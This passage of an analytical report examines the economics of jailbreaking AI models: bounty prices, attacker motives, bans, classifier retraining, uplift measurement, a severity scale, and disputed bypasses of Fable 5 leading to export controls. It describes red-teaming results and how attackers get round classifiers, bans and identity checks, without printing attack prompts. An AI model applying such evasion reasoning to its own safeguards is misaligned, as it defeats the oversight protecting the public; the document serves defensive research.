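| Universal jailbreak in Anthropic's later campaigns | Up to $35,000 | Anthropic |

The published figures may overstate what brokers pay, because they are advertised maximums and a high offer is also good publicity. Public lists can also be too low. SecurityWeek reports that Operation Zero's chief executive said the company's rivals were probably paying more than their lists showed.

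There seems to be no public price list of this kind for jailbreaks. Criminals visibly buy access to models instead, through stolen API keys or resold services. The closest figure for the cost of developing a jailbreak comes from FAR.AI, which jailbroke two leading models for under $300 each.

Substitutes probably explain much of the gap between phones and AI models. A spy who wants the messages on one particular phone has to get into that phone, but someone who wants an answer from an AI model can often get it from another model or a person. A jailbreak is also harder to sell, because a buyer can copy the prompt and pass it on, and the company can retrain its classifier.

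A cheap attack can still do a lot of damage. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveyed public price lists in early 2026 and found that brokers pay much less for flaws in edge devices, the equipment that connects an organisation's network to the internet. State-backed attackers use those flaws to break in. An exploit can be cheap because it is easy to produce, so a low price for a jailbreak might mean that the model is easy to jailbreak.

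### What each resource buys

An attacker with plenty of money can still be held back by lacking one thing that money doesn't easily buy. Herley describes this in bank fraud, where stealing passwords was cheap but criminals also needed people to pass the money on. Each of these people could be used for only one or two transfers, so the difficulty of finding them limited the whole business. For someone planning a biological attack, the equivalent might be laboratory skill, in which case beating the classifier faster would hardly speed up the plan.

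The value of extra time depends on how long the attacker needs the model. Someone with no deadline can wait for a new jailbreak or for another company to release a less guarded model. The weapons engineers in Yemen needed help for months, so a jailbreak that lasted a day would have helped them little. Quick retraining therefore discourages people who need continuing help, but it does little against someone who wanted a single answer and already has it.

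Subject expertise makes an attack easier because a trained chemist can ask a narrower question and recognise a wrong answer. The chemist also has other ways to get the information, including textbooks, colleagues and their own experiments. Expertise could therefore raise or lower the effort an attacker puts in, since experts have a better chance of success per hour but usually need the model less.

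Skill with language models raises an attacker's success rate without improving their alternatives to the model, and one skilled person can supply jailbreaks to many others. Allodi and colleagues describe how criminals who attack large numbers of computers mostly take exploits from a shared pool instead of writing their own. If the same happens with jailbreaks, the relevant skill is that of the best supplier willing to sell or publish them. A buyer can't acquire years of laboratory experience this way.

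Losing accounts makes failed attempts more expensive. At a tenth of a cent per message, the shortest median search in Lowd and Meek's experiments, about 9,000 queries, would cost $9. If the attacker also lost a $5 account on one query in ten, the same search would cost about $4,500.

An attacker with enough computing power can search for a jailbreak automatically, but can also run an open model on their own machines, where there may be no classifier. A well-equipped attacker may therefore look less persistent than a poor one, who has more reason to keep testing the free model because they can't afford the hardware or a paid alternative.

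AI agents reduce the cost of labour. Suppose an agent costs $2 an hour to run and a specialist costs $50. To break even on a $25,000 gain, the specialist has to succeed at least once every 500 hours, but the agent only has to succeed once every 12,500. Even if the agent took ten times as long as the specialist to find a jailbreak, it would still cost less, and the attacker can run a hundred copies at once. However, the attacker still has to recognise a useful answer, and a hundred agents are easier for the company to notice.

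Wang and colleagues ended their main study of bug bounties in 2024, partly because AI tools spread among bug hunters in 2025. The flood of worthless reports that followed suggests that AI had at that stage reduced the effort needed to make an attempt more than the effort needed to succeed. Anyone repeating the study now would need to measure the two separately.

### When a wish to do harm means less effort

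Attackers who intend harm will probably try harder than bounty hunters when success is worth far more than a prize, no other method would work, and they don't expect punishment. A state programme stuck on a step that only one model can help with fits that description. So does a criminal business that can reuse a jailbreak thousands of times, because it can spread the cost of finding the jailbreak over all those uses.

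Attackers who intend real harm will probably try less hard when another tool would do, when a failed attempt could lead to arrest, or when the model's answer is only a small part of a plan that will probably fail anyway. Most people who want to write a scam email have no reason to spend 30 hours on a jailbreak, but a bounty hunter may well spend that long on the same email because the prize depends on it.

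Motive also varies with the target. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used freedom of information requests to collect reports of serious incidents in essential services in 2024. All five cyberattacks reported for healthcare in England were ransomware, while 36% of the attacks described by the US cybersecurity agency CISA concerned espionage. Five incidents are very few, and CISA chooses which attacks to publicise, but a blackmailer and a spy would value access to the same hospital differently. Ali and Hicks also criticise earlier research on AI agents for assuming that a bounty's reward matches what a real attacker would earn or what the victim would lose. Each kind of attacker needs a separate estimate, so replacing the bounty with one larger number wouldn't fix this.

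### Attackers who don't count the cost

The economic studies are mostly about people who attack many computers for money, and Herley says his argument covers only attackers who want a profit. He also describes an attack that falls outside it, in which hackers spent several hours getting into the accounts of the journalist Mat Honan and wiped several of his devices. Honan lost no money directly. Herley thinks anyone hoping to make money from the break-in would have been disappointed, so someone estimating effort from profit would not have expected the attack.

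For people who want prestige, difficulty can be part of the attraction. Allodi and colleagues allow for this by counting praise on hacker forums as revenue. But in the simple model, *V* stays the same when the classifier improves. If breaking a famous safeguard earns more admiration the longer it has gone unbroken, *V* rises as *p* falls, and a better classifier could attract more attempts. Advertising a classifier as unbroken may also increase the value of breaking it.

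Someone committed to a cause may value success very highly but lack the means to pursue it. If attackers succeed once per 1,000 hours of work on average, a person who can spare only 40 hours has about a 4% chance, however motivated they are. Ideology can also rule out some alternatives to the model. A group that doesn't trust outsiders enough to hire an expert, for instance, would put more effort into the model.

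Highly targeted attackers, such as industrial spies, are difficult to model. In an earlier paper, Allodi and Massacci explain that nobody can predict these attackers' motives and targets, and that there is little or no data to test a model against. They recommend planning how to respond to such attackers instead of trying to predict them.

People who act on impulse may not weigh effort and risk against gain in any consistent way. An angry person might give up after one refusal and feel differently the next day, in which case even a weak classifier could prevent an attack by causing a short delay. Another might keep trying for hours without thinking about arrest, so even a high chance of getting caught would do little to deter them.

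## What changes when accounts can be watched, banned and replaced?

A laboratory test usually scores one attempt at a time against a classifier that doesn't change. On a real service, the company may have stored the attacker's earlier conversations, and it may later ban the account or retrain the classifier on the attempts that got through. Attackers also adapt by opening new accounts, buying access from someone else and trying other methods. So how much a failed attempt sets an attacker back depends largely on what the company does afterwards.

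### Blocking in real time

Of these tools, only blocking acts before the attacker has the answer. The attacker then has to spend time rewording the request or doing that step without the model. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks requests for things like ransomware and mass data theft as they arrive on its most capable models.

A blocked attacker also learns immediately that this version of the request failed. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the notice that a user gets after asking for code to exploit a known flaw. The notice suggests rephrasing the request if the block seems wrong, and mentions a programme for verified security workers. This advice is as useful to a criminal as to a student who was blocked by mistake. Facebook varies and delays its reactions to spammers so that they learn less from them, but a chatbot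 can hardly delay a refusal by a day.

### Reviewing stored conversations

Automated systems and investigators can review a conversation after it ends and spend far more time on it than a real-time classifier can. The attacker already has the answer by then, but may still lose the account, and the company gets an example to learn from.

None of this works if the company hasn't kept the conversation. Many business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the AI company stores neither their prompts nor the answers. The existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic began to require storage for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered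 Models*. By default no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

Banks and other regulated businesses found Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of that data and send any flags to the customer's staff. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. OpenAI previewed a similar system in August, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's staff see only the category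 and severity of an alert, which they can use to decide whether to act.

Both designs should work well against attackers who use stolen credentials, because a customer such as a bank has a strong reason to stop them once it finds out. The designs look weaker if the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic's version leaves the review to the customer, and OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation to check the customer's explanation.

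### Joining requests and accounts

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that judging a user's history detects more misuse than judging each request separately, because requests that look harmless individually can be harmful together. Detection based on a user's history was still imperfect.

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 had the same feature. Guru and colleagues gave it their maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 attack techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts because the spies had built software around Claude that carried out successive stages of a break-in with little human help. A classifier that examined only one of those stages would not have detected this automation.

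To hide such a pattern, an attacker has to spread the work over more accounts or more time, which makes it slower and harder to manage. But a 30-day window limits what the company can link, since it covers only about a sixth of a six-month project. Resold access also makes linking harder, because one account may carry requests from many unrelated people, and one person's requests may arrive through many accounts.

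### Bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That isn't a count of attackers, because Anthropic also bans accounts for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer it. Users made 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. If unappealed bans were wrong equally often, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably lower, because people have more reason to appeal a mistaken ban, though some wrongly banned users may have opened another account or gone to a competitor instead.

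A banned attacker loses the account, any unused subscription and the time it takes to set everything up again. This loss can be minor for an organised group. The reseller that served virologists, for example, was back within days. The attacker loses even less if the account belonged to someone else. Anthropic describes a market in which brokers sell stolen API keys to resellers, who bring in new keys as the old ones run out. The activist who attacked European political parties blended requests made with such keys into the owners' own traffic. Blocking a stolen key also cuts off the customer who owns it, so the company has to be fairly sure before it acts.

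### Retraining on new attacks

A company can also accept that some attacks will get through, look for them, and quickly retrain the classifier to stop similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* on six published kinds of jailbreak. They gave the defence one or a few successful examples of each kind. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per kind, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained an input classifier on these imitations and harmless queries. They then measured how often new attacks still worked.

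After one example of each kind of attack, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 (99.6%) for similar attacks and more than 15 (93.6%) for altered versions. Across both sets, the average success rate was 12% when the researchers retrained the classifier without imitations and about 1.3% when they used the full number. Text-matching rules written by a language model worked well on attacks that resembled the examples but much less well on the altered ones.

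Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if attackers could study the retrained classifier and try again. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, but the researchers say this is partly because the harmless queries used in training came from the same collection as those used to measure refusals. They also assumed that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards.

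*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how a classifier's performance changes over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A test in the first weeks would have given a miss rate that was accurate at the time but soon far too low.

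Piet and colleagues then retrained the classifier every week on its own past decisions, without new human labels. It missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% without retraining, when both versions wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries. Retraining on correct human labels did no better. But about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from just 76 templates on one website, so many later attacks were earlier ones with a different question attached. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the classifier or adapt to it. Retraining a classifier on its own decisions can help it keep up with gradual change, but if it misses a completely new attack, retraining teaches it to treat that attack as harmless.

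The best evidence from a live product comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how its staff used to find each new threat, label examples and retrain the classifier by hand. That took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and they could handle at most four a month. Now language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and other programs check these examples and favour those that the current classifier gets wrong. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Between April and June 2026, this system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor examples.

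In two cases for which Ming and colleagues give error rates, false positives fell sharply:

| Type of request | Harmful requests caught, before and after | Harmless requests wrongly blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 43% → 99% | 18% → 1.5% |
| Role-play | 97% → 98% | 67% → 1.7% |

By contrast, Anthropic found that its retrained Fable 5 classifier flagged more routine coding. Sangfor's original classifier had been very bad at these requests, so it had more room to improve. The harmless training examples probably helped too, by teaching the classifier that a subject or style isn't harmful in itself. Over six updates, most scores on six general benchmarks rose, and the rest hardly fell. Small side effects could still add up over a longer period. If each of 14 updates wrongly blocked another 0.05% of harmless traffic, the total would be 0.7%, or 14 times the refusal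 rate of Anthropic's second-generation classifiers.

The 16 hours don't include the time taken to notice the attack or to review the update before release. Sangfor's system alerts staff to a cluster of unfamiliar traffic only once it contains 30 conversations, so a careful attacker who needs five answers might never trigger an alert. If an attack goes unnoticed for three weeks, cutting the update time from ten days to one reduces how long the attack works from 31 days to 22. Faster retraining is much more valuable to a company that also notices attacks quickly.

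Automatic retraining gives attackers something new to exploit. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the system adapts may design attacks around it, and Sangfor keeps a human check partly to stop outsiders from corrupting the training data. Attackers can also automate changes to their attacks. The Russian spies in Anthropic's report had AI agents check whether security products detected their malware and rebuild it until it went undetected. Those products were not AI safeguards, but the same approach could reduce how long any update stays effective if it blocks only one version of an attack.

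### Giving verified users fuller access

The text of a dual-use request often doesn't show who is asking, so companies have started to vet users. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme has three levels of access. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 get the standard safeguards. Vetted defenders meet fewer refusals when they analyse malware or test a patch, though the safeguards still block tasks such as stealing passwords. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive, not more capable, for authorised attacks on real systems. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company also limits its least restricted model to vetted organisations, and security teams can apply for access.

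When a company gives verified professionals fuller access, it can block more doubtful requests from everyone else without stopping as much legitimate work. An attacker who wants that access then has to pass the verification checks or take over the account of someone who has. OpenAI therefore requires individual users of its most permissive models to have a phishing-resistant login.

These accounts are also more valuable to steal. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes. One criminal group used automation to get past identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces, and elsewhere tricked real people into completing the checks for it. AI companies' checks may be stricter, but even a perfect identity check can't show what someone intends. One member of a Chinese-speaking espionage group had been an intern at a security company and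 was interviewing for a job at another.

### A fixed test and a continuing contest

A test can make a classifier look weaker than it would be in use if it leaves out monitoring and bans, or stronger if it leaves out attackers' ability to replace banned accounts.

| | In a typical test | On a live service | Effect on the test's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A grader often shows how close an attempt came | The attacker sees a refusal or an answer and has to judge whether the answer is right | Understates robustness |
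| Number of tries | One per recorded attack, or no limit | As many as bans and the price of new accounts allow | Overstates robustness with one try, may understate it with no limit |
| Fear of detection | None, because testers have permission | Attackers may lose accounts or face arrest | Understates robustness against people who fear this |
| Time available | Days or weeks against one version | Months or years, while both sides change | Either |
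| Repeating a success | One success usually counts | Some attackers need one answer, others need help for months | Understates robustness against those who need lasting help |

Government testers get the most feedback. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute classifier scores, models without safeguards and internal documents. At critical times, its staff were in daily contact with the testers. This helped the testers find weaknesses, and after one universal jailbreak Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of only fixing that flaw. A criminal with the same skills but none of this help would probably need many more hours to find the same weaknesses.

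The number of tries can change the result even more. Suppose that a classifier blocks 99.9% of attempts and that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. A test that tries each recorded attack once reports a success rate of 0.1%. An attacker who gets *n* tries succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.999^*n*

That is about 2% for 20 tries and 63% for 1,000. If the company bans an account after 20 tries and a new one costs $5, the attacker can buy 1,000 tries for $250. If the company recognises the same person and bans each new account after two tries, the price rises to $2,500. The classifier is equally accurate in all these cases. (Real attempts aren't independent, because variations on a bad idea tend to fail together, so 63% is too high for someone with only one idea.)

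For an attacker who needs continuing help, it also matters how long a bypass lasts. If it takes *F* days to find one and the company closes it after *L* days, and this keeps repeating, the attacker has working access for a share of the time equal to

*L* / (*L* + *F*)

The one high-risk bypass found in Anthropic's second-generation system took 30 hours to find, or just under four working days. If bypasses like that stayed open for 22 days, the attacker would have access 85% of the time. If the company closed each one within a day, the attacker would have access 21% of the time. If the company still took 22 days, but each update also blocked related ideas and made the next bypass take ten times as long to find, the figure would be 37%.

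In the first two cases, someone who needs only one answer would have it after four days. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn against relying on rapid response alone where one harmful answer could directly cause great damage.

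## When does a bypass give an attacker real help?

In a contest, a jailbreak succeeds when the model gives a forbidden answer. An attacker who intends real harm has to act on that answer, so it needs to be correct, complete, and better than anything the attacker could easily get elsewhere. The keyword-filled answers that did best in Anthropic's first bounty mostly did not meet these requirements.

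### Jailbroken models give worse answers

Many jailbreaks give the model extra work, for instance by disguising the request, which makes its answers worse. Anthropic measured this loss on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics. The model normally scored 74%, but some jailbreaks reduced its score to as low as 32%.

The fall is even bigger than it looks. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, then

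score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

A score of 74% means that the model can answer about 65% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 32% means that it can answer about 9%. Suppose a plan needs five correct answers, the attacker can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, and the model's errors are independent. The model would get all five right about 12% of the time at full ability, and less than once in 100,000 times at the lowest ability. An expert who recognises mistakes can keep asking. At the lowest ability, this would take about 11 attempts per correct answer instead of one or two, or more, since models tend to repeat the same mistake. A large loss of ability could therefore stop a novice but only slow an expert down.

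The loss varied a good deal between jailbreaks. Anthropic found this concerning because it suggests that attackers can develop new jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability. An attacker who has found several will use the one that preserves the most, so neither the 32% nor an average over all jailbreaks shows how capable a model that attacker would have. Bounty hunters have less reason to look for that jailbreak, especially if half the normal detail is enough to earn the reward.

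### Better than what?

An accurate answer is no help to an attacker who could have got it just as easily elsewhere. What matters is the counterfactual uplift:

uplift = chance of success with the jailbroken model − chance of success with the best alternative

An attacker who doesn't jailbreak Claude Fable 5 can still use Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request. A perfect jailbreak would give the attacker roughly the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 and which Anthropic gives to vetted organisations without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes results for both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on several hacking tasks.

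| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a known Firefox crash into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Find a flaw that crashes an open-source program | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Find a flaw there that also lets an attacker write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

A jailbreak that left the stronger model's ability intact would greatly help someone who wants to exploit Firefox, but would help very little with reproducing a known flaw. A real jailbreak would reduce the model's ability, so it is useful only if the share that remains is larger than the weaker model's success rate divided by the stronger model's. For the Firefox task that ratio is 10%, so a jailbreak could remove most of the model's ability and still be useful. For known flaws it is 93%, so if a jailbreak removed even a tenth of the ability, the attacker would do better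 with the weaker model, Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which the attacker may also have to get past, but they are much weaker than Fable 5's. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could restart or go back whenever it was blocked. The attacker completed 57% of a set of short hacking tasks against Opus 4.8's usual safeguards and 5% against Fable 5's.

### What novices gain from a model

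Without an AI model, many people would search the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between the two conditions over two months. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task in one condition. The study used eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

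Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The experts could search the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite safeguards. This figure is a poor measure of how well a classifier stops weapons requests, because the tasks were test questions about dual-use biology, much of which the safeguards probably allow on purpose. Participants could also switch to another company's model after a refusal, and some had experience testing language models. But a patient attacker can also switch models and gain that experience, and much of what they need to learn may look like ordinary biology.

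The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with the models' help, so the novices were not using all the help the models could give. If the same is true of attackers, testing the jailbroken model alone will overestimate how much they gain from it.

Practical work is a further obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices worked in a real laboratory. Access to AI models did not improve the main outcome, which was whether participants completed a sequence of tasks modelled on a genetics workflow. Few people in either group completed the sequence, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect. Participants with AI access got further through the procedures and found it easier to start. But their confidence in the models' helpfulness fell between the second and eighth weeks, and 40% of them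 never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

The two studies are compatible, since someone can learn the right answer and still be unable to carry out the experiment. But neither study covers the models of late 2026, and a well-funded group can hire people with laboratory skill. In its system card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in chemistry or biology, although it judged that the model did not reach the company's threshold for designing novel weapons.

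### A scale for severity

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes, and the first question they settle is uplift.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output speeds up experts and could do severe damage |
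| Breadth | The technique works on only one flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total to one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor may raise the result, for instance if a narrow trick reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, regardless of the other three scores.

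Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical cases rated severe, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw, which no other tool can do at the time. In another, someone gets the same result from a present-day model, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated informational.

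Comparing a jailbroken model with an attacker's other tools is a sensible way to measure what the jailbreak adds, but it can hide a danger that several companies share. Suppose jailbroken models from three companies could each help with the same attack and no other tool could. Each company could score its own jailbreak as zero by pointing to the other two models, even though the attack would become impossible if all three fixed their jailbreaks. The comparison must also include only tools that attackers can actually use. A weaker model that could do the job without its safeguards is a real alternative only for people who can get past those safeguards.

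A rating can also quickly become too low. A secret jailbreak scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score once someone posts it online, so the company would have to reassess it that day.

### What testers found before Fable 5's release

The draft scale arose from a dispute over Fable 5. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had outsiders attack its cybersecurity safeguards in several ways.

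| Testers | What they attacked | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak, and two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | No successful jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, then partial success on longer tasks after about two more days |
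| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One method that exploited a Firefox flaw, after five days of adapting it to the final safeguards |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5 | No harmful answers to single requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks |

By 5 June the public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took on the order of 1,000 hours. No one had found a universal jailbreak, but by the same arithmetic as for earlier bounties, the rate could still be as high as about one per 330 hours. Participants were also attacking a different model from Fable 5. It had the same classifier, but the probe that screens traffic for the classifier was a version trained for Opus 4.8. Few people attacked Fable 5 itself in the private bounty, partly because that bounty was short and required identity checks.

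The rules also made the attack harder than it would be in real life. Participants had no programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges both limits. Its own automated attacker could return to earlier points, which is one reason to take the 5% seriously. However, Anthropic considers many of the tasks behind that figure too simple or dual use to indicate a significant weakness.

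Anthropic based most of the bounty's testing on tasks that its older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete. When testers failed, the safeguards had therefore probably stopped them, not the model's lack of ability. But success on such a task wouldn't have shown any uplift over those older models, so the bounty left open how much an attacker would gain from a bypass.

### A bypass claim within days

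Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Soon afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed on X that he had got past its restrictions and obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. He posted screenshots and what he said were the model's hidden instructions.

In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and that this is possible with nearly all language models and doesn't switch off the separate classifiers. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't written some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

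The distinction between the model's refusals and the classifiers is valid. If Opus 4.8 wrote the answers that Fable 5 hadn't, the classifiers may have worked as intended by diverting the requests. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and its review of recent use could easily have missed a bypass that its systems didn't recognise. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, treated the restriction as simply broken.

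### The export controls of 12 June

A second report had much greater consequences. Researchers at Amazon, which also offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of the report, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic on 12 June from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Ma (2026) reports in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

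Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company wrote that if the government applied that standard to the whole industry, it would essentially stop all new releases of leading models.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read the Amazon findings and denied that they described a jailbreak. She thought the researchers had asked for things defenders need. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a similar argument that defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, so a model that can't do these things is worse at protecting software. He feared that officials without technical knowledge would end up banning any model that can help secure code.

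The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the concern that if people can jailbreak a leading model into producing the means for cyberattacks, the wrong people may get them, which is a risk to national security.

Anthropic's own documents gave that worry some support. Mythos 5 could turn most of the Firefox crashes in Anthropic's test into working exploits, and Anthropic disclosed in the system card on release day that British testers had partly broken Fable 5's safeguards and were still improving their attack. An official who heard about another bypass three days later could hardly know at once whether it was trivial or an early sign of something worse. Users would lose some weeks of access if the model was withdrawn by mistake, but criminals might gain exploits that nobody could take back if it was wrongly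 left available.

Even so, the order fit that risk poorly. It didn't bar American criminals from using the models, and it applied only to Anthropic, although other companies' models might have had the same weakness. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the Commerce Department most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets it privately tell a company it needs an export licence. The department has used this power fairly often for computer chips, but never this broadly. Some people suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security suggests that the department could have ended the speculation by explaining what the threat was, what would remove it and whether other models posed it too.

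Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That makes a grudge against Anthropic a less complete explanation, though the government gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the tasks in the Amazon report to other models. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same demonstration. On the draft severity scale, the capability gain would apparently be zero and the finding informational.

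This is strong evidence that those particular results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do on other software. In Anthropic's test on open-source programs, Opus 4.8 found a flaw that caused a crash in 61.5% of targets, against 80.0% for Mythos 5. If Opus 4.8 can find only flaws that Mythos 5 can also find, it would find about 77% of them, and would find all of a random five about 27% of the time. A short list of flaws could therefore look harmless even if the technique gave full access to Mythos 5's ability to find them. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, but it publicly mentions only "a number of" flaws, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the test was.

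Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the new classifier barely hinders an attacker who wants the results in the Amazon report, but it wrongly blocks more requests from honest programmers. The classifier would be more useful if the technique could also find flaws that Opus 4.8 can't.

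Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had restricted Fable 5, so some of the department's own staff apparently thought highly of the original safeguards.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce". Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks.

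The episode may also make people less willing to report problems. In posts on X that Ma quotes, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that companies might now be less willing to discuss possible weaknesses with the government. A company that expects a minor finding to take its product off the market has a reason to commission fewer tests or ask testers narrower questions. The public record of jailbreaks might then look better even if the safeguards had not improved.

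### Was the bounty result wrong?

The Amazon report is consistent with the bounty results. Bounty participants had to get the model to carry out offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or building ransomware, and a universal jailbreak had to work on most or all of them. The Amazon researchers mainly got the model to find flaws, which Anthropic regards as a borderline case that its safeguards block only out of caution. Their success didn't require a universal jailbreak, and at the end of June Anthropic still knew of none for Fable 5.

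The bounty's thousand hours equal about six months of full-time work for one person, but the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several steps of an attack. It had not got the model to complete long tasks reliably, so it hadn't met the bounty's standard either. The institute also warns against using its time to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because it had to work quickly and adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

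Anthropic said it expected the safeguards to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The British result is roughly consistent with that expectation, and so is the bounty result if most participants were much less effective than the institute's staff. Only the British test gives much idea of how long a similarly skilled team would need to break the safeguards.

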